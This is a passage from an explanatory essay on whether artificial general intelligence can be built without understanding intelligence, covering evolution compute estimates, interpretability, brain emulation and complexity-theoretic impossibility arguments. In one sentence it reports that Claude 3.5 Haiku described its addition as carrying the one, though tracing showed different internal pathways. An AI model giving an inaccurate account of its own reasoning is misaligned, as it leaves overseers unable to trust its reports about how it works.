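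A later experiment with 900 people partly answers Morin. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex replaced the wheel with four sliders for some participants and assigned a payoff at random to each of the 20,736 possible settings. Reasoning couldn't help these participants, because the payoff for one setting gave no information about any other. Payoffs still rose from one generation to the next, as people kept the settings that happened to have high payoffs. Other participants had sliders that followed the physics of the wheel, and they did better. In the second of two experiments, most of their advantage came from the first three generations. Understanding therefore speeds up improvement, at least early on, but isn't necessary for it.

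In these experiments, the people in the chains tuned an existing wheel and didn't have to invent it. Saral and colleagues point out that inventing a new kind of device may demand more reasoning.

### Evolution as a blind engineer

Natural selection produced new kinds of things, including brains, without any understanding. Chalmers's argument from evolution depends on the premise that if a blind process could produce human-level intelligence, people can too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) describe two ways to interpret this premise in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. It could mean that a problem solved by a blind process can't be very hard, so clever engineers should be able to solve it, or that engineers could run an evolutionary process on a computer until intelligence appears. Only the second version doesn't depend on human insight. The first assumes that engineers are clever enough,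 which someone who believes in cognitive closure doubts.

Both versions also assume that the evolution of intelligence wasn't a fluke. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, anyone who asks how likely it was must live on a planet where it evolved, because only intelligent beings can ask. People therefore can't tell from their own existence whether intelligence is easy to evolve or almost impossible.

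How much this objection weakens Chalmers's argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. One rule, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if one were a random member of all observers. Every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so under this rule that finding is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. A second rule, the self-indication assumption, adds that one should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence is common, there are about 10^1000 times as many observers as if it is that rare, so under this rule it is almost certainly common. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. It seems unwise to rely much on that conclusion.

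Under the first rule, the details of Earth's history still count as evidence. Luck probably played little part in getting from the first nervous systems to octopuses and crows, since their learning abilities evolved separately. The timing of human evolution is informative too, as the physicist Brandon Carter first argued. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets that complete all n steps in time, the share that finish within a fraction f of the habitable period is roughly

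f^n

On Earth the process took about 4.4 billion of 5.5 billion habitable years, so f is 0.8. With seven hard steps, the probability is 0.8^7, or about 21%, which is not surprising, but with a hundred it falls to about 2 in 10 billion. This timing makes a long series of lucky accidents very unlikely, but it is consistent with a few steps, however hard. Some of those steps may have come before brains evolved, for instance at the origin of life, and engineers don't need to repeat them.

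### The price of repeating evolution

If evolution wasn't a fluke, rerunning it might work, but the cost would be enormous. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computation animal brains have performed since neurons first appeared. Most animals are tiny, so Cotra takes a nematode worm as typical, with about 10^4 operations a second, and assumes a population of 10^21. Over roughly 10^16 seconds, this gives

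10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses an energy-based method and suggests 1.79 × 10^40 instead. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year, depending mainly on how detailed the model of each neuron has to be.

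By comparison, the largest training run that Epoch AI, a research institute, knows of took about 5 × 10^26 operations; 10^41 is 200 trillion times as many. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 10^41 in about twenty years. But the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and twenty more years of that growth would multiply it by about 76 billion, to more than anyone could pay.

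The computation required could be higher still, because these figures cover only the brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that a simulation also has to include the world the animals live in. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 operations a second. One such world would add almost nothing to the total, but a separate one for each of Cotra's 10^21 worms would multiply the total by about 50 million. A faithful simulation of the Earth might need far more computation.

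On the other hand, evolution was an inefficient way to produce intelligence, because much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could avoid much of this inefficiency, but they can't say whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Results from neural networks suggest that the reduction could be very large. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 operations a second, the largest known training run used less computation than one minute of animal evolution. Training runs of about that size have produced systems that write working software, which is far more than natural selection achieves in a minute.

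Those systems had a great advantage over the first worms because they learned from text that people had written. Even if intelligence on Earth was a fluke, engineers can start from that text instead of waiting for another fluke.

### Solutions that nobody designed

Training a neural network is also a search, but a less wasteful one than evolution, because the training program calculates each change instead of trying changes at random.

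Sometimes researchers can work out afterwards what the training found. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network had arrived at a method based on waves. It converted the inputs a and b into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies w, and combined them using identities that students learn in trigonometry:

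cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the network then computed cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct, and added up the results over the different frequencies w. Nobody had programmed it to do this, and the researchers discovered the method only by reverse-engineering the trained network.

Large models are much harder to reverse-engineer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only part of what happened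 inside the model. At the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team that Nanda leads said it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to partial methods that help with particular problems. As of 2026, researchers can find many of the concepts a model represents and can sometimes change its behaviour by altering them, but nobody can fully explain how any leading model produces its outputs.

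Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that AI has generally advanced in this way. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he concludes from seventy years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by which he means search and learning. Chess researchers spent decades trying to give programs the knowledge of human masters, but the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions. Sutton describes a similar history in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, building in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' insights into their own thinking mattered so little.

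Developments since 2019 mostly support Sutton. Epoch AI attributes most recent progress to scale. But Sutton is generalizing from tasks where it was easy to tell success from failure, and people also invented the general methods he favors. Even Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, assessed chess positions with a formula people had designed, although it tuned the formula's numbers on thousands of games between masters. Sutton also doubts that large language models follow his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn by imitating people and not from their own experience.

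Whether or not he is right about that, neural networks are a counterexample to the general premise. Engineers who couldn't explain how to write an essay or prove a theorem have built machines that do both. A defender of the premise would have to claim that the abilities AI still lacks are different in kind and can't come from training without a theory.

### Copying a brain

Another way to build an intelligent machine without a theory of intelligence would be to copy a working brain in software. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be human-level AI. This argument avoids the objection about lucky planets, because evolution has already found the design and engineers only have to copy it.

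The usual plan for copying a brain, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in a 2008 report, starts with a preserved one. A machine cuts it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photographs each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, where neurons connect. The map shows which cells are connected, but it doesn't directly show how they behave. A working copy also needs the strength of every synapse, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, and what chemical signals spread between cells. It needs the rules by which synapses change in order to learn anything new, and a body, real or simulated, to provide sensory input.

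Scientists have made the most progress on mapping how neurons are connected. John White and colleagues published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In 2025 another group of laboratories published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses. They had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the neurons in that volume while the mouse was alive.

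Images of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain is roughly 1.2 million times larger, so imaging it at the same resolution would take up about 1.7 million petabytes. Computing power for a simulation is less of a problem. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, a simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of activity, and an electrically realistic one about 1.2 million. For the 10^11 neurons of a human brain, that comes to between 10^14 and about 10^17 operations a second. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 simple operations a second.

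The hardest part is turning a wiring map into a working brain. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain from its wiring and the likely neurotransmitter of each cell, and otherwise treated all the neurons as identical. When they stimulated the simulated sugar sensors, the model correctly predicted which neurons help to start feeding. That is impressive for such a crude model, but it is far from simulating a fly that can learn and find its way around. The worm is a reason for caution, because its wiring has been public for four decades and no emulation yet reproduces everything it does. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals often travelled in ways that the wiring diagram didn't predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

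Emulation would therefore require a lot of knowledge about neurons, but no theory of how their activity produces thought. The main things scientists lack are measurements and knowledge of which details they can safely leave out. They can study both in worms and flies, where they can compare a copy with the original. None of this seems to be a mystery in Chomsky's sense, although scanning a human brain in enough detail might cost too much.

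### What a blind search still needs

Someone who thinks understanding is essential can reply that these searches were less blind than they look. The students who improved the wheel were given a track, a clock and four movable weights by experimenters who knew the physics. Evolution took place across a whole planet, and nobody had to invent its test, which was survival. Engineers have to supply the equivalents themselves: an architecture, a goal, data and enough computation. If choosing these correctly takes a theory of intelligence, then training networks or simulating evolution only postpones the need for one.

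The architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers and connections, and training can only find solutions that the architecture allows. Some computer scientists argue that training can't find general intelligence even if the architecture allows it. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It lets each word in a text draw directly on any other, and it suits chips that do many calculations at once. These are good reasons to use it, but they fall well short of a theory of intelligence. Many later refinements came from trial and error. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tested several variants of one of its parts and found that some worked better. He offered no explanation, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

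To set a goal, engineers must be able to recognize good performance, but they don't have to explain it. Recognizing it is easy for a chess game or a computer-checked proof, but harder for a year of scientific research, where nobody may know until the end whether the work was any good. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take using 2020 methods to build a model that would transform the economy. The amount depends on how long the model has to act before it receives a useful signal about how well it did. Her middle estimate is 10^31 operations if that takes about half a minute, 3 × 10^34 if it takes about nine hours, and 10^38 if it takes a year. Engineers who found a quick test for a skill that usually takes a long time to judge could reduce the computation by a factor of millions, but finding one might take real insight into the skill.

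Data can also make up for missing knowledge. Cotra estimates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. Children learn to talk from far less language, so people evidently don't know how to build everything that makes human learning so efficient. Developers have compensated by using more text.

Computation can similarly substitute for understanding. Cotra observes that an ordinary neural network "doesn't require researchers to understand how the brain works much." She also considers a far more compact design, with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes (750 million). Her middle estimate for training it is 3 × 10^33 operations, about 30,000 times fewer than for an ordinary network with the year-long signal. But to design it, researchers would have to learn how the genome builds a brain or find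 something equally good on their own, and Cotra doubts they could do so quickly.

Building AGI doesn't require a fixed amount of understanding. People need to know enough about learning systems to make the search feasible with the resources they have, and they can learn much of that by trying things and keeping what works. If humans are incapable of understanding the theory of intelligence, finding AGI may take more resources, perhaps more than anyone could ever have.

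## Mathematical arguments that the search must fail

A blind search can find a design that nobody understands, but only if it finishes in time. Some researchers claim to have proved that a search for AGI can't finish in time. Their argument uses complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

### Problems that take too long

A party host might have a list of conditions for the guest list, such as "invite Ann or Carl, or leave out Bob". Deciding whether any guest list meets every condition is an example of the satisfiability problem. With 100 possible guests there are 2^100 guest lists, or about 10^30. A computer that checked a billion lists a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Faster methods exist, but in the worst cases the time they need still grows exponentially with the number of guests.

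Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n^2 or n^3. If n is 100, n^3 is only a million. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a fast method for satisfiability would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for satisfiability. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem is tractable. Nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, and *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses whether AI might.

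### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that creating AGI by machine learning is intractable. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human-level intelligence is possible in principle, but they deny that anyone can find one in practice.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect any number of examples of how people behave in different situations, without errors or bias, and can use any learning method that exists now or ever will. Real engineers have to make do with text scraped from the internet and the methods of the day. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even for Dr. Ingenia, it must be intractable for real engineers too.

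The formal version of the task is a problem they name AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n binary digits, which can encode a picture, a conversation or anything else a computer can store. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia draws examples from D, the distribution of situations and human behaviours, and has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

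Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. On the right, the fraction is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a very low bar. Suppose that situations are 100 digits long, the margin is 1/n^2, and people might show 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours in each situation. Choosing at random would succeed 1% of the time, so the program has to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as its chance of finding one isn't negligible.

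To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a more abstract problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the data are strings of n binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and there is a promise that one of two things is true. Either a fast program of at most a certain length predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length is right with a probability above

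1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For long strings, this is practically the same as tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which of the two is true. It sounds easy, because perfect prediction and coin tossing are so different, but a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that it is intractable.

The proof then works by contradiction. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

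1. Give the method the labelled strings as if they were situations and human behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on new strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best results.
4. If that program does clearly better than tossing a coin, conclude that a perfect program exists. If not, conclude that there isn't one.

Every step is fast, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is not tractable, no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

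Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any system people build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call current systems "decoys" that must differ from people in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They also rule out building a mind in parts. If a machine could quickly learn each human ability separately, and engineers could quickly combine them, that would be a fast way to learn the whole, which would contradict the theorem. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported the result as meaning that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AGI by machine learning.

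### Arbitrary data and human data

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof doesn't establish anything about human behaviour in particular. Van Rooij and colleagues describe D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a fast process can generate. The proof needs this freedom because its first step applies Dr. Ingenia's method to strings that have nothing to do with people. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still learn nothing from those strings, and then it wouldn't help with Perfect-vs-Chance.

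The proof does show that, given the usual assumptions about NP-hard problems, no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce. But computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant founded the mathematical theory of learning in 1984.

Guerzhoy supports this objection by showing that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions. The proof doesn't depend on the data coming from people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, and prove in the same way that learning to label those photographs is intractable. Yet neural networks have been good at labelling them since 2012. One could even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones, which only requires measuring their average brightness.

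Satisfiability shows where the reasoning goes wrong. The problem is hard in general, but it becomes easy if each condition mentions only two guests. "Invite Ann or Bob" then means that leaving out either one forces the host to invite the other. A computer can follow chains of these consequences. If inviting Ann eventually forces the host to leave her out, and leaving her out eventually forces the host to invite her, no guest list will work. If no guest is in this position, some list will. The work grows in proportion to the number of guests and conditions, so a computer can handle a million of them in seconds.

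A proof that satisfiability is NP-hard therefore doesn't show how hard a particular list of conditions is. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, because real designs have structure that good methods can exploit. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar point about arguments from complexity in general, and adds that people can sometimes accept an approximate answer or avoid the hard problem. Structure in the problem would help Dr. Ingenia, but approximation wouldn't, since the theorem already covers programs that barely beat chance.

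Human behaviour is highly structured. People mostly write grammatical sentences, and chess players make legal moves. Van Rooij and colleagues do require that a fast process can generate D, and van Rooij has treated this restriction as important on social media, but it excludes very little. It allows data in which every "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, a procedure designed to scramble its input beyond recognition.

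People can compute hash functions with pen and paper, so someone might object that human behaviour includes some patterns no machine could learn. Guerzhoy answers that the pattern may be much easier to learn if the data include the person's written working, and that leaving the working out makes the problem artificial. Guerzhoy adds that programs already exist for most procedures of this kind that people carry out, so a machine could learn to use the program instead of rediscovering it from examples.

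Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than that of real engineers, but having to learn from every possible D makes it harder. The theorem therefore puts no lower limit on the work real engineers face.

### Inductive bias

A proof that did apply to human behaviour would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learning system find some patterns more easily than others. No system can learn without them. Suppose each input is a string of three binary digits, each answer is 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the correct answers for six of the eight possible inputs. The other two answers can be filled in four ways, all of which fit the data perfectly. Each missing answer is 0 in two of these and 1 in the other two. If all patterns are equally likely, no learner can do better than guess at the missing answers.

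According to the No Free Lunch theorems, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A method can do well only if its built-in assumptions suit the problems it is used on. Mathematics alone can't settle whether they suit the problems in our world.

Image recognition is a good example. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors to every part of a picture. That builds in the assumption that a cat looks much the same in one corner as in another, so the network doesn't have to learn about cats separately for each position. Its error rate on the test images was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

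With the wrong inductive bias, even a simple pattern can be practically impossible to learn. Suppose somebody secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of 100 binary digits, and labels each string according to whether it has an odd or an even number of ones in those positions. There are 2^100 possible choices, and every wrong choice gives the right label exactly half the time. A guess that is almost right therefore does no better than one that is completely wrong, which leaves training by small adjustments with practically no guidance. *The subset parity learning problem* compares a closely related situation to having a box that gives a true "warmer" or "colder" reading about once in 10^30 presses and a random one the rest of the time.

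But someone who knows what form the rule takes can find the secret positions from little more than 100 of the same examples, by treating each string as an equation and solving the equations with ordinary algebra.

This only partly supports the case for AGI. Nobody has shown that present methods have the right inductive bias for general intelligence, and Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a method that does. That failure would be permanent, but it would come from bad luck or limited insight, and no theorem implies that it will happen.

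### The authors' position in 2026

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest still cite the theorem as the reason why AI systems can't realistically scale up to human cognition in the foreseeable future. They also repeat their claim that such systems are decoys, which careful tests or even common-sense questions can expose. By then *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, had accepted Guerzhoy's rebuttal. Restating the theorem doesn't answer the rebuttal, because a reply would have to prove that human behaviour itself is among the patterns that no fast method can learn.

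Their claim about existing systems is also hard to reconcile with what language models do. The next word a person writes is a piece of human behaviour, and the text so far is part of the situation. A model that picks from tens of thousands of possible words produces a plausible continuation far more often than chance, and the bar in the theorem is only slightly above chance. Van Rooij and Guest could reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more and more complex. But then it doesn't predict failure at any particular level of complexity, including the level people deal with.

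Much of their concern is about explanation. Radboud University's announcement of the 2026 article compares AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they knew what caused them. The tables don't explain the tides. This may be a good reason for psychologists not to treat language models as theories of the mind, but it is no reason to think that AGI is out of reach, since sailors could get into harbour without a theory of the tides.

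Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would cover only one route to AGI, finding a program by studying examples of what people do. A machine that can do people's intellectual work doesn't have to behave like a person, just as a chess program doesn't have to make the moves a person would. Engineers can instead reward a program for getting the right answer, whether or not a person would have reached it. Someone copying a brain would have a map of its wiring as well as a record of its behaviour, and someone with a theory of intelligence could write the program directly.

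Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes an awkward consequence of extending the claim to every physical process. Evolution is a physical process that produced people, so if producing them was intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. He also finds that many sceptical arguments that seem to be about what machines can compute are actually about what they can learn from a feasible amount of data.

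### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument is largely of this kind, although they present it as a claim about the limits of mathematics. They first made it in a 2022 book. A recent essay, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restates it and responds to critics. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, and so is the environment in which people use it.
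2. Computers can only run mathematical models, so a computer could be generally intelligent only if it had an adequate model of that behaviour.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, either by writing equations or by training a network.

Therefore, no machine will ever be AGI.

In Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a complex system has parts that change each other as they interact. It also constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its behaviour depends on context, and new kinds of behaviour keep appearing, so no fixed list of possible states describes it. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as most machines, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations.

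They accept that the mind is only matter, and call their position a strict form of materialism. They also argue that faster computers won't help if nobody has the right model, because the computers will only run the wrong one faster.

### Ergodicity and the losing gamble

The main mathematical idea in the argument is ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if watching one example of it for a long time gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. Throwing a fair die 6,000 times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does throwing 6,000 fair dice once. But if half the dice in a box have a one on every face and the other half have a six on every face, throwing them all once still gives an average of 3.5, while throwing any one of them repeatedly gives an average of either 1 or 6.

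The formal definition uses a rule T that carries a system from each state to the next without changing the overall probabilities. The system is ergodic if every set of states that T never leads into or out of has a probability of either 0 or 1. The box of dice fails this test, because the dice with ones form a set of probability 1/2 that never mixes with the rest. For an ergodic system, the mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that, from almost any starting state x, the average of any measurement f over time approaches its average over all states:

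(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(T^(n−1)x)] → E[f]

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which works out at

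√0.9 ≈ 0.949

per round, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, players who started with £100 have an average of about £13,150, but a player who won exactly half the rounds has 52p. Only about 14% of players end up with more than they started with. A few enormous winners account for the high average, and anyone who used it to predict their own future would probably be badly wrong.

### From the gamble to machine learning

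Training a neural network also relies on an average. The training program adjusts a network f to reduce its average loss on n examples,

(1/n) × [loss(f(x_1), y_1) + … + loss(f(x_n), y_n)]

where each x is an input and y is the correct output. What matters in use is the expected loss on new cases. Statistical learning theory guarantees that the two will be close only if there are enough examples and the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human behaviour and its surroundings, because both are non-ergodic and keep producing new kinds of situation. No sample of the past can represent them adequately, so excellent results in training and testing guarantee nothing about the future.

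They are right that there is no guarantee, but that doesn't make failure certain. People have no guarantee either. Doctors who trained before 2020 had never seen a case of Covid-19 when it arrived, but they already knew a good deal that helped them treat it.

Nor does non-ergodicity by itself make a process hard to model. The gamble is non-ergodic, and a single sentence describes it completely. Its growth rate even has a stable average if one measures it with logarithms:

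(ln 1.5 + ln 0.6) / 2 ≈ −0.053

Anyone who watches one player for long enough can discover this number. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which they say lack such regularities. But then the gamble can't support their conclusion, and they need a separate reason to believe that human behaviour has no regularities that a machine could learn and apply to new cases.

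Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests using new material will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data. The evidence from 2026 goes against this prediction. GPT-6 Astra usually beat the median person in puzzle environments that were new to it. Landgrebe and Smith distrust benchmarks, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis wasn't a benchmark result, and it couldn't have been in the training data because nobody had found it yet. These successes show that training on existing data can produce abilities that extend well beyond that data, though they don't show that machines can handle everything people can.

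### Whether AGI needs a perfect model

Rapaport reviewed the book in 2023, and much of his criticism is about the second premise. He distinguishes simulation from emulation. One system simulates another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by whatever method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same internal steps. Landgrebe and Smith maintain that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport replies that most AI researchers aim only at simulation, and that their systems don't have to match any particular person exactly, because human abilities vary widely and AGI only has to fall somewhere within their range.

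He also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith hold machines to a standard that people can't meet. They write that driverless cars need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers are nowhere near that reliable, and a driverless car would be an improvement if it caused fewer serious accidents. They also warn that a machine with an inadequate model of language might miss a pun or respond to a cry for help with a routine question, but people make both mistakes too.

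Rapaport goes further and argues that an intelligent system has to work with an incomplete model. He draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote in 1985 that every model ignores most of the world, and that anything that tried to take in every detail would be too overwhelmed to act. Weather forecasting relies on incomplete models. The atmosphere is a complex system that no model captures fully, but forecasts for the next few days are accurate enough for airlines to rely on.

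Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist and that language models are among them. They argue, however, that intelligence depends on the whole system, because drugs and diseases that disturb only part of the brain can seriously impair intelligence. But damage that impairs one working design doesn't show that every other design needs the same parts, just as a car's uselessness without a wheel doesn't show that a boat needs wheels.

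Landgrebe and Smith's account of human intelligence creates another difficulty for the second premise. They say that intelligence is the ability to respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that the brain has this ability. Yet no brain contains an adequate model of the world in their sense, so a physical system can respond well without one. They could reply that brains do this in a way computers can't imitate, but that is what their argument was supposed to prove.

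### Unknown methods and impossible ones

The third premise, that nobody can obtain an adequate model, could mean two things. Rapaport distinguishes an "epistemic cannot", which means that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, from a "logical cannot", which means that no method of doing so could exist. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith claim the logical version and compare it to the proof that no program can solve every halting problem. But that proof covers every possible program, while they offer a long survey of existing methods that fall short, which supports the epistemic version at most.

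In their book, Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model. But they say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger revolution than the invention of calculus, and that leaders in the field, such as the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that people who lived before calculus couldn't have imagined it either. He adds that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite in support of their view explicitly rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible.

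Landgrebe and Smith still say in their 2026 essay that AGI is mathematically impossible, but in several places they defend a weaker claim. They write that the necessary models "cannot be obtained", and that they don't think the human mind can create mathematics that could model complex systems as a whole, even with the help of computers. This is a claim of cognitive closure about complex systems, and it needs the same kind of support as any other such claim. They provide little beyond the failures so far and their confidence that the failures will continue.

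Landgrebe and Smith intend their argument to cover every route to AGI that uses a computer, but their arguments against particular routes vary in strength. They discuss the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. They correctly object that this shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Their case against hand-written programs and methods that don't yet exist relies on the general claim that nobody can model a complex system.

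Landgrebe and Smith are least convincing about copying a brain. They point out that a simulation based on fundamental physics would need the exact state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. But the usual plans for emulation would simulate neurons and synapses, on the assumption that most of the finer detail doesn't matter. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one path through a non-ergodic process, and would be no better at predicting an open environment. But AGI doesn't have to predict the world better than people do. A machine that reproduced a competent person's thinking, including their uncertainty about the future, would already be generally intelligent.

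## Whether steady improvement must reach the goal

Nobody has proved that the search for AGI must fail, but that doesn't mean people who keep searching must succeed. Harris concluded that they must in his 2016 TED talk, saying, "We just need to keep going."

### Improving forever without arriving

Suppose a machine scores 40 on a test of general intelligence, and AGI requires 100. Its score rises by 20 points in the first year, 10 in the second and 5 in the third, and each later gain is half the one before. The machine gets better every year, forever. But the gains add up to

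20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 40

so the score creeps towards 80 and never passes it.

If the gain in each year is instead 20 divided by the number of the year, the gains are 20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on. They also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, and the score passes 100 in year 11.

| Year | Score if each gain is half the last | Score if the gain is 20 divided by the year |
|---|---|---|
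| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 75 | 76.7 |
| 4 | 77.5 | 81.7 |
| 11 | 80.0 | 100.4 |

After three years the scores differ by less than two points, which could easily be measurement error. Someone with only those results couldn't tell which machine would reach 100.

The argument from continued progress is therefore invalid as Harris states it, because AI could keep improving and never become AGI. His appeal to the brain doesn't fix this, because it shows only that a score of 100 is possible. A ceiling of 80 could come from the methods people use, the effort they can put in or the ideas they can have.

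### What the argument needs

The simplest way to fix the argument is to assume a minimum yearly gain. If the score rises by at least one point a year, it will gain the missing 60 points within 60 years. If the minimum is a hundredth of a point, it could take up to 6,000 years, but the score would still reach the goal. Harris may have been picturing this kind of progress, which is slow but doesn't keep getting slower.

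The argument would also work if AGI meant mastering a finite list of tasks, and AI mastered at least one more each year without losing any. But AI can improve without mastering new tasks, for instance by doing the same ones faster or more cheaply, and it might never master the last few.

At a minimum, the argument requires that future gains add up to more than the remaining gap. This nearly restates the conclusion, so it needs its own evidence. The score must also measure progress towards AGI, and it might not if research is taking the wrong approach entirely.

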